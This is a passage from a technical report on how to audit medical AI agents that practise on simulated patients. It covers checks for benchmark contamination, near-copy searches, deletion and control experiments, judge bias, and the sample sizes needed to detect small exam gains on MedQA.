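Contamination of the base model usually raises the score with and without practice by the same amount. Suppose a model recalls the answers to M of an exam's N questions and answers a proportion a of the others correctly. Its expected score is:

score = M + a × (N − M)

If practice teaches the agent no medicine, a stays the same. Any gain must then come from a difference in recall:

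gain = (1 − a) × (M with practice − M without practice)

Each extra recalled answer adds less than one mark on average, because the model would have answered many of those questions correctly anyway. The table uses an imaginary exam of 1,000 questions. In the contaminated cases, the model's training data included 200 of these questions and their answers. The model correctly answers 80% of the questions it doesn't recall, unless practice raises that figure.

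| Situation | Score without practice | Score after practice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean exam; practice teaches nothing | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| Model recalls all 200 answers both times; practice teaches nothing | 840 | 840 | 0 |
| Clean exam; practice raises accuracy to 85% | 800 | 850 | 50 |
| Model recalls all 200 both times; practice raises accuracy on the rest to 85% | 840 | 880 | 40 |
| Stored cases raise recall from 120 answers to 200 | 824 | 840 | 16 |
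| The comparison prompt lowers recall from 200 answers to 100 | 820 | 840 | 20 |

Contamination can hide some real learning. When practice raises accuracy to 85%, the model answers 50 more questions correctly on the clean exam but only 40 more on the contaminated one, because practice cannot improve answers the model already recalls.

Contamination can create a false gain if the practised agent retrieves a case that helps the model recall a partly memorised answer. Daniel's case might do this for the Cancún question. In the table, stored cases help the model recall 80 answers, but it would have got 64 of those questions right by reasoning, so the gain is only 16.

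The stored texts are unlikely to have produced all of the 51-question gain that Li and colleagues measured with GPT-4o just by helping the model recall memorized answers. They would have had to do so for at least a third of the 150 questions the base model got wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal's models could rebuild only 6% to 17% of the questions they got wrong. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o was not among those models and rebuilding a question is an imperfect measure of memory.

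The nine-question lead over Medprompt is easier to explain by memorization, since the simulated patients would need to prompt recall of the answers to only nine of the 108 questions Medprompt got wrong. But Medprompt's worked examples come from MedQA's training questions, which should prompt recall of the exam at least as well as simulated patients do.

A false gain can also arise if the comparison makes recall harder for the base model. The base model might receive reworded questions, or have to answer at once with a single letter, while the practised agent sees the original wording and can reason first. In the table, the base model recalls 100 fewer answers under such a comparison, which creates a gain of 20 questions. The answer format can change the gain a great deal, whether or not memory is the reason. In Li and colleagues' results, the practised agent gains 51 questions over GPT-4o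 answering directly, but 23 over GPT-4o reasoning step by step.

Different models may also have seen different questions, so contamination cancels out when comparing two agents only if both use the same version of the same base model. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, models' rankings on all 208 forecasting questions correlated only moderately (0.53) with their rankings on the 94 uncontaminated ones.

Editing exam questions so that the remembered answer becomes wrong would help to detect a false gain in score caused by recall. For example, the Cancún question could be changed so that the culture grows a bladder bacterium listed among the options. If the practised agent still chose chlamydia more often than the base model did, its stored cases would be biasing it towards the old answer. The cause could be a memory of the exam or a rule applied too broadly, and checking how closely the stored cases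 resemble the original question would help to distinguish the two.

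## Searching the practice cases for near-copies of exam questions

A team that runs a simulated hospital has all its practice cases on file and can compare them directly with the exam questions. This makes near-copies easier to find than exam questions the base model saw in training, for which auditors often depend on statistical tests that Zarzecki and colleagues found unreliable. Deciding how similar a case must be to count as a copy is harder.

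### Four levels of closeness

An exam question might read, "A 29-year-old woman comes to the clinic because of six months of loose stools and bloating. She also has itchy blisters on both elbows, and blood tests show that she lacks iron. What is the most likely diagnosis?" The options are coeliac disease (the correct answer), Crohn's disease, lactose intolerance and irritable bowel syndrome. In coeliac disease, gluten, a protein in wheat, triggers damage to the gut. The blisters are the deciding clue because coeliac disease can also cause an itchy, blistering rash that is not typical of the other three conditions.

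Four simulated patients could match this question to different degrees:

| Level | Simulated patient | What matches the exam question |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | Alice, whose file repeats the question word for word | Everything |
| Reworded text | Carla, 29, with half a year of diarrhoea and a swollen belly, itchy blisters on her elbows and low iron | Every detail, in different words |
| Same findings and answer | Tom, 44, with two years of diarrhoea, itchy blisters on his knees and low iron | The findings that decide the answer |
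| Same disease only | Grace, 61, who has thin bones and broke her wrist in a minor fall, but has no rash or bowel trouble | The diagnosis |

Grace's case is clearly legitimate study material, Alice's and Carla's clearly are not, and Tom's is harder to classify. Medical students read about patients like him in textbooks, and nobody objects when a similar patient appears in the exam. The rule an agent would draw from his case, that diarrhoea with itchy blisters suggests coeliac disease, would also help in a real clinic.

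A reasonable test for a near-copy is whether the case and the exam question share details that the disease does not explain. Coeliac disease explains why Carla and the woman in the exam question both have blisters and low iron, but not why both are 29 and have been ill for six months. When several such details match, the case probably derives from the question, and the team should remove it.

Tom's case shares with the exam question only what the disease itself produces, so the team can keep him. Removing every patient like him might not be practical, because version 3 of Agent Hospital had about 1,240 practice patients per disease, and many typical exam questions probably had a match of this kind. But the team should report the exam gain separately for questions with and without such a match. If the agent improves only on questions with a match in its memory, it has learned to recognise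 particular patterns, which is much less than learning medicine.

This search can miss a copied case if someone changes the incidental details. Daniel's case imitates the Cancún question, but his age, the length of his illness and his sexual history all differ. Only a record of the patient cases' sources would reveal the connection.

### Comparing runs of words

As with training data, the search that needs the least computation looks for identical runs of, say, eight words. OpenAI counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3 and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4, according to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023).

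This search would find Alice's file. It would miss Carla's file if the file began, "For half a year, Carla, who is 29, has had diarrhoea and a swollen belly," because that sentence shares no two consecutive words with the exam question.

The search would also flag some unrelated cases. Suppose another patient's file begins, "A 29-year-old woman comes to the clinic because of six months of headaches." This sentence shares a run of twelve words with the exam question but has nothing to do with coeliac disease. Exam writers and language models both tend to open with the patient's age, sex and complaint, so matching on short runs would flag many unrelated patients. Requiring a run of 13 words would exclude the woman with headaches but would also miss more lightly edited copies.

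Answer options can also cause false matches. Yang and colleagues cite two unrelated algebra questions that match because both offer the same four combinations of "true" and "false". Comparing the question text without the options avoids this. A simulated hospital may spread a patient's findings over several files, as Zhang's does, so the auditor should join them into one text before searching for matches.

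Yang and colleagues had a language model reword benchmark questions, checked each new version for overlap with the original and tried again if the check caught it. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters scored 54.8% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, and 85.9% after training on the reworded test questions and answer options. Training on Chinese translations gave a score of 80.9%. An auditor therefore cannot rule out near-copies just because the practice cases are in Chinese and the exam is in English.

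Rewording also happens by accident. Yang and colleagues found that a set of programming exercises generated by GPT-3.5 contained reworded versions of 12.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. GPT-3.5 also wrote the patients in version 1 of Agent Hospital. The finding may not hold for medical cases, but it is a good reason to search them for reworded exam questions.

Newer filters still have this weakness. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for problems equivalent to those in two programming benchmarks. They then applied the filters that several AI developers have described to these equivalent pairs. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the filters removed 10.87% of the pairs for one benchmark and 0.57% for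 the other.

### Comparing meanings

The next search compares meanings. It relies on the same kind of number lists, called embeddings, that Agent Hospital's search program uses. The usual measure of similarity between two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Two lists that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1, and two at right angles have a cosine of 0. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

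Carla's case should score as very similar to the exam question even though the two share no run of words. But Tom's and Grace's cases may also score fairly high, as may the case of a patient with Crohn's disease. A cutoff low enough to catch the real copies would also flag most gastroenterology patients.

An auditor also can't reuse a cutoff from another study, because typical cosine values depend on the embedding model and the texts. Spiesberger and colleagues examined the closest matches for the programming benchmarks and found that 60% to 85% of those with a cosine above 0.8 were real duplicates. For a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles, the highest cosine for any pair was about 0.4.

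It is safer to inspect a fixed, generous number of the closest practice cases for each exam question. For one programming benchmark, Spiesberger and colleagues found an equivalent problem for 75.9% of the test items when they checked the 100 closest matches in each part of the training data. The single closest match was equivalent for only 28.4%.

A team has less to search when the agent uses an experience memory, because a stored text can directly affect an exam answer only if the program retrieves it. In version 3 of Agent Hospital, each prompt contained three solved cases and four rules, so a team would have at most 8,911 retrieved texts to log and check for the full exam of 1,273 questions. The retrieval program also ranks texts by similarity of meaning, so it will probably put a near-copy in the prompt for the question it matches, even if the memory holds hundreds of thousands of texts.

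### Comparing findings and answers

In the last step, a clinician or a language model reads each pair and assigns it to one of the four levels. The reader checks whether the correct answers match, whether they depend on the same findings, and whether the two texts share details that the disease does not explain. Comparing diagnoses is not enough, because the correct answer to many exam questions is a test or a treatment. If the invented question were about which food the woman should avoid, the reader would have to check Tom's treatment plan for gluten.

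The search should cover the rules as well as the patients. The rule "IF diarrhoea and itchy blisters, THEN suspect coeliac disease" contains everything in Tom's case that helps with the exam question, but a search based on long runs of words would miss it because it is far too short. In Zhang's experiments, half of the rule cards were about 128 characters or shorter.

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the reader, and Spiesberger and colleagues used a Gemini model. Spiesberger's team labelled 190 pairs by hand to check its reader. The model recognised at least 96% of the exact or equivalent pairs and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the unrelated ones. It did worse on partial overlaps, missing 30.4% of those pairs for one benchmark and 16.5% for the other. Patients like Tom, who partly match an exam question, might cause similar difficulty.

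Even a low rate of false alarms can create a lot of manual work. If a model wrongly flagged 5.5% of 8,911 unrelated texts, a clinician would have to check about 490 by hand, which would take a few days. The clinician should also read a sample of the pairs that the model did not flag.

### A worked audit: MedAgent-R1

*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) describes a small language model that looks up guidelines, drug information and research abstracts before it answers. The model practises on exam questions instead of simulated patients, but its practice questions can be searched for near-copies in the same way. The team first trained it on worked solutions to 38,000 questions, then had it practise on another 12,000 with automatic rewards for correct, well-supported answers. They tested it on four medical benchmarks, including MedQA.

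The audit compared the worked solutions with the test questions. Runs of eight words overlapped by 0.12% for MedQA and by at most 0.24% for the other benchmarks. The 0.12% is presumably a share of word runs, because 0.12% of the 1,273 test questions would be 1.5 questions, which is not a whole number. Either way, one or two fully copied questions would produce roughly this much overlap.

Chen and colleagues then inspected by hand every pair with a cosine similarity above 0.9. They found only 12 such pairs across all four benchmarks. Eight shared just stock phrasing, such as the patient's age and sex, as in the example of the woman with headaches. The team removed the other four from training, and the results did not change.

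Finally, after the team had finished collecting its data, physicians wrote 100 new questions about guideline updates from 2025. MedAgent-R1 answered 73.0% of them correctly, compared with an average of 75.12% on the benchmarks. The new questions are the best part of this audit because the training data can't contain copies of them.

However, Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that this rules out inflation from memorised questions. The 95% Wilson interval for 73 correct answers out of 100 is 63.6% to 80.7%, so the model's true accuracy on such questions could be more than ten points below its benchmark average. The new questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones. Accuracy on the four benchmarks ranged from 67.85% to 81.00%, so differences in difficulty could easily hide a modest effect of memorisation.

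The audit covers the worked solutions but not the 12,000 questions used in the second stage of training or the base model's earlier training text. Its cutoff of 0.9 is also strict. Carla would probably score above it, but Tom might well fall below, and the team does not report how many pairs fell just short.

The worked solutions also came partly from MedQA's training questions. Teams may legitimately train on these, but removing four near-copies does not remove the advantage of practising on the same kind of question. Spiesberger and colleagues measured how large this advantage can be by training Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on those questions and on the other half, which the model had not seen.

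Accuracy did not rise on a related set of detective puzzles, though Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those both before and after training. Training on the most similar non-duplicate texts barely helped with MuSR either. The team calls this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improves on one benchmark without improving at the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

### MedEvoEval: the same patients again and new ones

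The 700 simulated patients in Zhang's test environment, MedEvoEval, are conversions of questions from the Chinese part of MedQA. Two physicians compared 50 of the patients with the original questions and agreed that the diagnosis was the same in all 50. The patients are near-duplicates of exam questions by design, which is fine for a test of consultations. But if an agent practised on them and then took the Chinese MedQA exam, its score would be a poor measure of what it had learned. Zhang has released the patients publicly, so other teams could do this without realising it.

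The doctor agent went through the same 500 patients four times, the first time with its memory off. Zhang then tested it on 200 other patients. The table shows how often it gave a fully correct diagnosis.

| Patients | Memory at the start | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| The same 500 | Switched off | 46 (9.2%) |
| The same 500 | Empty | 68 (13.6%) |
| The same 500 | Lessons from one pass | 138 (27.6%) |
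| The same 500 | Lessons from two passes | 171 (34.2%) |
| 200 held-out patients | Switched off | 52 (26.0%) |
| 200 held-out patients | Lessons from all three passes | 59 (29.5%) |

Starting with an empty memory, the agent had to learn from patients as it met them, and it gained only 22 correct diagnoses. The next pass added 70. By then, the memory included a lesson from each of these same patients, written after the manager compared the agent's diagnosis with the correct one.

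On the held-out patients, the full memory added seven correct diagnoses, or 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 10.5. Of the seven outcomes Zhang compared, only the number of turns and the combined measure of quality and cost improved significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

A modest benefit to diagnosis and treatment is still possible. The agent reached the overall pass mark for 25.5% of patients, up from 18.0%. The p-value was 0.04 before the correction and 0.20 after it.

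With memory, the agent's accuracy rose by 25.0 points on the familiar practice patients, from 9.2% to 34.2%, but by only 3.5 points on the new, held-out patients, from 26.0% to 29.5%. The final scores aren't comparable because the held-out cases were much easier for the agent even without memory.

The first of three complications Zhang names is that repeated passes both show the same patients again and enlarge the memory, so the rise to 34.2% can't be attributed to either alone. The small gain on new patients suggests that seeing the same patients again matters more, but the two groups of patients differ too much in difficulty for the comparison to be conclusive.

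Second, the agent kept adding lessons to its memory during the held-out test. Lessons from earlier held-out patients could have helped it with later ones, so even the 3.5-point gain may not come entirely from practice on the original 500. Freezing the memory before the test would prevent this.

Third, the held-out patients come from the same source as the practice patients. Zhang reports that the two groups share no case content, but the held-out group could still include a patient like Tom.

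In another experiment, Zhang froze the memory and gave the agent the same number of rule cards for each of 100 patients. The cards were either the ones most relevant to the patient or ones the program had retrieved for a different patient. The agent made 30 correct diagnoses with relevant cards and 25 with mismatched ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. The only significant change was that the agent ordered 0.28 more tests per patient with relevant cards. This tests whether relevance matters, but it does not distinguish near-copies from cards that help for more general reasons.

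### Deleting the nearest cases

An auditor can separate them by deleting the near-copies from memory and running the exam again. For an agent like the one in Agent Hospital, the test would work as follows:

1. For each exam question, find every stored case that has the same text, a reworded text, or the same findings and answer.
2. Delete those cases and any rules drawn from them. The retrieval program will fill the gaps with the next most similar texts, so repeat the search until no near-copies remain.
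3. Have the agent answer the question again with everything else unchanged.
4. Restore the memory, delete the same number of cases at random along with their rules, and run the question again. Repeat this several times with different random cases.

The random deletions show how much the score falls simply because the memory is smaller or because the model's answers vary between runs. The share of the gain that depends on near-copies is then:

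share = (score after random deletion − score after near-copy deletion) / (score after random deletion − score of the base model)

With GPT-4o, Li and colleagues' base model answered 1,123 MedQA questions correctly, and their practised agent answered 1,174. Suppose the agent scored 1,173 after practice cases were deleted at random and 1,138 after the near-copies were deleted. Then 35 of the 50 extra correct answers left after random deletion, or 70%, would depend on near-copies, and most of the improvement would be narrow. If the agent instead scored 1,170 without the near-copies, the share would be only 6%. Near-copies would then explain little of the gain, although recycled knowledge and better elicitation could still explain it.

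Deleting a random case is a weak control. In a large memory, a random case is usually about some other disease, and the program would never have retrieved it for the question, so deleting it doesn't change the prompt. The auditor should add another run that deletes retrieved cases with the same disease but different findings, such as Grace's. If deleting Tom's case lowers the agent's score much more than deleting Grace's, the close match matters. If both deletions lower the score equally, the agent is probably using general information about coeliac disease.

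An agent that learned from Tom early in its practice may have treated later patients differently and written different rules about them. Deleting Tom and the rule from his case leaves those later rules in place. The strictest version of the test repeats the whole practice without the near-copies, which takes far more computing than running 1,273 questions again. Retraining is the only direct way to test a system like MedAgent-R1, which stores what it learns in its parameters. Its second stage of training alone took about 55 hours on eight graphics processors.

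The deletion test can also underestimate how much the agent has adapted to the exam. Near-copies of other exam questions stay in memory, and the agent may learn from them how such questions usually work. Spiesberger and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a model's parameters. The effect may be weaker in an agent that reads only a few retrieved texts at a time, but it isn't safe to assume that it is zero. Deleting the near-copies of all exam questions before the agent answers any of them would remove most of this help.

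## Designing comparisons that isolate the effect of practice

Deleting near-copies from an agent's memory shows how much of its exam gain depends on them, but not whether the rest of the gain required simulated patients. Researchers can test this by giving the same exam to several versions of the agent, each with different text added to its prompt.

### Six versions of one agent

The table shows what each version of the agent would read along with the exam question about the 29-year-old woman with coeliac disease, who has loose stools, itchy blisters and low iron.

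| Version | Added text | What the version tests |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | None | Whether the base model could already answer |
| Reference text | The encyclopedia's passage on coeliac disease | Whether reading the patients' source is enough |
| Worked examples | Solved questions based on medical documents | Whether the agent only needs help using what it knows |
| Patient lessons | The rule from Tom's visit | The claim that practice helps |
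| Mismatched lessons | A rule of equal length from a visit by an asthma patient | Whether any text of this kind helps |
| Unrelated writer | A rule from a coeliac patient written by another developer's model | Whether the gain depends on one model's knowledge or habits |

Everything else should stay the same, including the release of the base model, the instruction to reason and the number of attempts. The team should run all six versions within a few days of each other, because developers sometimes update commercial models without notice.

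An agent can appear to have learned medicine when it has only learned to format its output correctly. In Zhang's test environment, the doctor agent must write each action in a fixed format, and one model, Qwen3.5, made at least one formatting error with 69 of 80 patients. A program that repaired the format and the names of tests, without changing any medical content, raised the model's average score from 0.339 to 0.461 on a scale from 0 to 1. That gain is larger than the 0.049 that memory added to another model's score on held-out patients. An agent could learn the format from its stored cases, so every version of the agent being compared needs the same repair program.

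### Reading and worked examples instead of patients

If the reference text helps as much as the patient lessons, the simulated hospital helped no more than reading an encyclopedia would. If the patient lessons help clearly more, reading alone can't explain the gain. The form of the text matters too, since Nori and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better with its own explanations than with experts' explanations. For a fair comparison, the base model should also rewrite the encyclopedia as IF-THEN rules without seeing any patients.

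If solved questions, given as worked examples, help the agent as much as lessons from simulated patients, it may only have needed reminders of how to use its existing knowledge (elicitation). Clearly better results with the patient lessons would count against that explanation.

Neither version of Agent Hospital includes an agent that only looks up the reference text. The nearest comparison is in version 1, where GPT-4, given solved questions from medical documents, scored within one question of the complete system.

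*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) compared several similar aids, but in simulated consultations rather than on the written exam. Its doctor agents could look things up in textbooks or on the web, see one worked example, reflect on their own reasoning, or keep a notebook from one patient to the next. The notebook comes closest to an experience memory. With it, the language model Llama 3 diagnosed 41.1% of patients correctly, an improvement of 19.7 percentage points. The published percentages fit 107 patients, so correct diagnoses rose from about 23 to 44, an increase too large to put down to chance.

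But Llama 3 also reached 41.1% by reflecting on its reasoning, which requires no earlier patients. A study that compared the notebook only with having no memory could have credited the whole improvement to experience. GPT-3.5, by contrast, did worse with every aid, and worst with the textbooks, so a team can't assume that reference text is harmless.

Practice in the exam's format can also help more than reading. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) cites two small medical models. Meerkat, which its developers trained on multiple-choice questions, beat its base model by 18.6% on medical benchmarks. Meditron improved by only 4% after training on a much larger body of clinical text. They had different base models, so the comparison is imprecise, but it's a good reason to include worked examples as well as reference text.

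### Lessons from the wrong patients

Mismatched lessons look like real ones but concern a different illness. If they raise the score as much as relevant lessons do, the content of the lessons hardly matters, and the gain probably comes from their format or from a longer prompt. If only relevant lessons help, format and prompt length don't explain the gain. The comparison also needs the version with no memory, because mismatched lessons can distract the agent and make relevant ones look better than they are.

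Zhang's experiment with relevant and mismatched rule cards also included a version with no memory. The agent diagnosed 30 of 100 patients correctly with relevant cards and 25 with mismatched ones. The published p-value of 0.424 implies that it got 15 patients right only with relevant cards and 10 right only with mismatched ones. With results differing for 25 patients, a split would need to be at least 18 to 7 to be significant, so the experiment could detect only a difference of 11 percentage points or more.

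Neither kind of card differed significantly from no memory on any of the nine measures. This doesn't rule out a useful effect, because an experiment of this size would miss most modest ones.

### The same questions as conversations

Practice might make an agent better at questioning patients, which the written exam doesn't test, so a team should also present some exam questions as consultations.

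AgentClinic builds simulated patients from MedQA questions. GPT-4 turned each question into a case file, and Schmidgall and colleagues checked the files by hand. One agent plays the patient, another reports test results, and a third judges whether the doctor agent's diagnosis matches the correct one. The doctor agent has 20 turns. The later edition has 215 of these patients, and *Medmarks* still includes the benchmark in 2026.

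GPT-4 diagnosed 51.6% of the patients correctly, although it answers roughly 78% to 90% of the written questions correctly, depending on the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 62.1%, and Llama 2 did worst, with 4.5%. A model's MedQA score only weakly predicted its success in conversation. GPT-4o, for example, beats the older GPT-4 on the written exam but diagnosed only 34.2% of the patients correctly.

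Part of this drop comes from removing the answer options, but gathering information matters too. With only ten turns, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 25%.

Zhang made a similar comparison with 80 patients and no answer options in either format. Qwen-Turbo gave 23 fully correct diagnoses when it saw the whole case and 8 when it had to ask questions. Kimi-K2.5 gave 10 when it saw the whole case and 21 when it had to ask, although its overall score, which also counts evidence and treatment, was lower when it had to ask. Researchers therefore can't assume that a gain in one format means a gain in the other.

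### Changing the model behind the patients

An agent may learn patterns specific to the model that writes its patients. To test this, researchers should generate a second set of simulated patients with another developer's model, using the same reference text. If the exam gain disappears, it depended on the first model. Patterns specific to one model can't explain a gain that remains, although both models may share the same medical misconceptions.

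The team should also have each practised agent treat new patients from both of the models that write patients. An agent that improves only with patients from the model that wrote its practice cases has probably learned how that model describes diseases.

Schmidgall and colleagues tried part of this by changing the model that plays the patient while keeping the case files the same. GPT-4 as the doctor scored 52% with GPT-4 patients, 48% with GPT-3.5 patients and 46% with Mixtral patients. They suggest that a model may have an advantage when it plays both roles. However, GPT-3.5 as the doctor also did slightly better with GPT-4 patients than with GPT-3.5 patients. The team also mentions a simpler explanation, that GPT-4 patients give more detailed answers.

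The differences are also small. Six percentage points is about 13 of 215 patients, which would be statistically significant only if the two sets of consultations gave different results for fewer than about 40 patients. Nobody rewrote the underlying cases, so this experiment doesn't show whether it matters who writes them.

### When the writer and the judge are related

When a language model marks the answers, it can favour an agent that learned from a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), a different team from Agent Hospital's, call this bias preference leakage in their paper of the same name. They count two models as related if they are the same model, if one learned from the other or from its output, or if they belong to the same family.

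Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 general prompts, then trained small "student" models on the answers. The same three models then judged pairs of students against each other. The leakage score measures how much more often a student wins when its own teacher is the judge. For Mistral 7B students trained on GPT-4o and Gemini answers, the score averaged 23.6%. If the two students were otherwise evenly matched, each would win about 62% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other's.

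The score fell to 8.9% when the judges were different models from the same series, and to 2.8% when they came from an older series. But the bias doesn't always appear when the teacher and judge are the same model. It was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

The leakage score also depended on how the student learned. It was 23.6% when training changed the student's parameters but −2.7% when the student only saw four of the teacher's answers in its prompt. An agent with an experience memory learns in the second way, so it may be much less affected. But Li, Sun and colleagues tested this with only one pair of teachers, and on general rather than medical questions.

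Multiple-choice MedQA has an answer key, so preference leakage can't directly raise its scores. It could raise scores in the simulated hospital, or on exam questions without answer options. Questions with definite answers showed the least leakage, so a diagnosis should be safer to mark with a language model than a treatment plan or the tone of a consultation.

In Zhang's experiments, Kimi-K2.5 both writes the lessons and marks the results, so leakage is possible. Zhang had Kimi and other models mark 100 of the held-out patients again. On the combined measure of quality and cost, the benefit of memory was 0.047 with Kimi's marking and 0.075 with DeepSeek-V3.2's. Leakage would have made the benefit larger with Kimi, so it probably doesn't explain this result.

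### An exam about an organ that does not exist

A team can exclude prior medical knowledge by inventing a disease. The base model can't have learned anything about it in training, so an agent that gets better at answering questions about it after treating patients must have learned something new.

Griot and colleagues built an exam of this kind, although the models they tested didn't practise first. A physician wrote a short description of an imaginary organ, the Glianorex, with its own hormones, diseases and tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the description into a textbook of about 35,000 words and then wrote multiple-choice questions from it. The exam had 488 questions in English, with French translations. Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

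The models averaged 63.8% without having seen the textbooks. Two physicians, who hadn't seen them either, each scored 27% on a sample of 100 English questions. The physicians rated the questions' quality at nearly 7 out of 7, so even questions that look good to experts can contain clues to their answers that a language model can use.

The answer options alone contained many of the clues. DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% on the full questions and 46.5% when it saw only the options. In its written reasoning, it sometimes preferred the most specific option or the one that sounded most like an exam answer. It also assumed that the imaginary diseases resembled real autoimmune ones and sometimes invented facts that happened to lead to the right option. It didn't tend to choose longer answers.

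Two medically trained models also beat their shared base model on the English questions, though not on the French ones. Medical training couldn't have taught them facts about the Glianorex, but it may have made them better at multiple-choice exams or at guessing by analogy with real diseases. Practising on simulated patients could improve an agent in either of these ways too.

The study doesn't establish that MedQA has the same weakness, because people wrote MedQA's questions. Models that did well on MedQA also tended to do well on the Glianorex exam, with MedQA scores accounting for about 60% of the variation in the English results. Skill at multiple-choice exams or general reasoning ability could explain this correlation.

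A test on invented diseases therefore needs its own score before practice, and a team can't assume that this will be the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Choosing the facts at random should bring it closer to 25%. Suppose a random draw decides that the imaginary Tarvin's disease raises magnesium in the blood, rather than calcium, potassium or phosphate, and the exam asks which of the four it raises. If the agent's accuracy on many such questions rises from 30% to 90% after practice, it has learned new facts from its patients. The team should also test a version of the agent that reads the description of Tarvin's disease without treating anyone, since that may work just as well.

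An improvement would show that the agent can learn new medicine from simulated patients, but not that such learning caused its MedQA gain. If the agent doesn't improve, the claim that it learns this way becomes doubtful.

### How many questions a 2-point gain requires

These comparisons need enough exam questions to detect small gains. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes accuracy on medical multiple-choice benchmarks as near its ceiling, so future claims will often concern gains of only a point or two.

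McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two versions that answer the same questions. If b questions are right only with practice and c are right only without it, the test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the exam has 2,000 questions, and practice turns 120 wrong answers right and 80 right answers wrong. The gain is 40 questions, or 2 percentage points, and the statistic is 40² / 200 = 8, which is significant. The exact version of the test is better when there are few disagreements. The 6.25% calculated for GPT-4's gain of five questions in Agent Hospital came from the exact version.

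The number of questions required depends on the gain, g, and on the share of questions, d, that only one of the two versions gets right. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, it is approximately:

n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²))² / g²

For a gain of 2 percentage points (g = 0.02), this gives:

| Share of questions that only one version gets right | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 2% (practice never spoils a right answer) | About 390 |
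| 5% | About 980 |
| 10% | About 1,960 |
| 25% | About 4,900 |

Choosing the right row requires a trial run. The share was 25% in Zhang's comparison of relevant and mismatched cards, but consultations vary more than multiple-choice answers. Two exam versions that each score 90% and make unrelated mistakes would differ on 18% of questions. Versions with the same base model share many mistakes, so 5% to 10% is more plausible.

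MedQA's 1,273 test questions are enough to give the team about an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point gain if the two systems being compared differ in whether they answer correctly on at most about 6.5% of the questions. If they differ on 10%, the chance falls to 62%.

The 72 questions that Li and colleagues used in 2024 are far too few to detect a 2-point gain, which would be about one and a half questions. If the two versions differed on 10% of questions, the exact test would detect such a gain only about 3% of the time. Even if practice never made a right answer wrong, it would have to correct at least six wrong answers, a gain of 8.3 points, for the result to be statistically significant.

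An agent that practised only on simulated patients hasn't used MedQA's 10,178 training questions, so the team can add some of them to the exam, provided none of those were used in the worked examples. A study limited to respiratory disease would still struggle to find enough questions, because the whole English collection has only about 720 on the subject, if their proportion is the same throughout.

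The calculation assumes a single main comparison. With five, a common correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.01, which raises the number of questions needed at a 10% share from 1,960 to about 2,900. It's simpler to name one main comparison in advance, preferably between patient lessons and the reference text rewritten as rules.

McNemar's test also treats the agent's memory as fixed. A different set of 10,000 patients might produce better or worse lessons, and adding exam questions can't measure that variation. The team should repeat the whole practice run at least three times with different patients and report every result.

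### From results to conclusions

A non-significant difference doesn't mean two versions are equally good. With 1,960 questions and a 10% share, the 95% interval extends about 1.4 percentage points on either side of the measured difference. In the table below, "about equal" means the whole interval lies within a margin the team chose beforehand.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Patient lessons and no memory are about equal | Practice did not improve the exam score |
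| Patient lessons and reference text are about equal, and both beat no memory | Reading would have been enough |
| Patient lessons and worked examples are about equal, and both beat no memory | Elicitation is enough to explain the gain |
| Patient lessons and mismatched lessons are about equal, and both beat no memory | The format or the extra text helped, not the medical content |
| Patient lessons beat the other controls, but the gain disappears with an unrelated writer | The gain depends on the first writer's knowledge or habits |
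| The agent learns the invented disease but does not improve on MedQA | It can learn new facts from patients, but these patients taught little that the exam needed |
| Patient lessons beat all the controls with both writers, and the lead survives deletion of near-copies | Practice added something useful for the exam that reading and worked examples did not |

These conclusions hold only if the team didn't adjust the agent after seeing its test scores. It should choose the following settings using MedQA's 1,272 development questions, and publish them before any version takes the test:

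- the exact release of each model and the dates of the runs
- the number of practice patients and the checkpoint to test
- the number and total length of the texts added to each prompt
- the search program, the instructions and the answer format
- the list of exam questions, including any exclusions for faulty answer keys
- the treatment of missing or badly formatted answers
- the main comparison, the smallest gain that matters and the margin for "about equal"
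- the number of repeated practice runs and the way to combine their results

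## Measuring clinical competence outside the exam and the simulation

Comparing an agent with the control versions on MedQA can show that practice caused an exam gain, but not that the agent has become better at looking after patients. Showing clinical improvement requires tests that share less with the exam and the simulated hospital.

Zhu and colleagues rank tests of medical agents by realism, from single questions to complete workflows inside a hospital's records system. For a claim about simulated practice, a test's independence matters at least as much. A conversation with a simulated patient is more realistic than a multiple-choice question, but if a language model made the patient from the same question, the two tests share a source. The table below lists tests roughly in order of their distance from the practice loop.

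| Measure | What it captures | Main cost | What it may still share with the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered exam questions | Whether the agent copes when the familiar answer is missing | A clinician checks each question | The exam's questions and textbooks |
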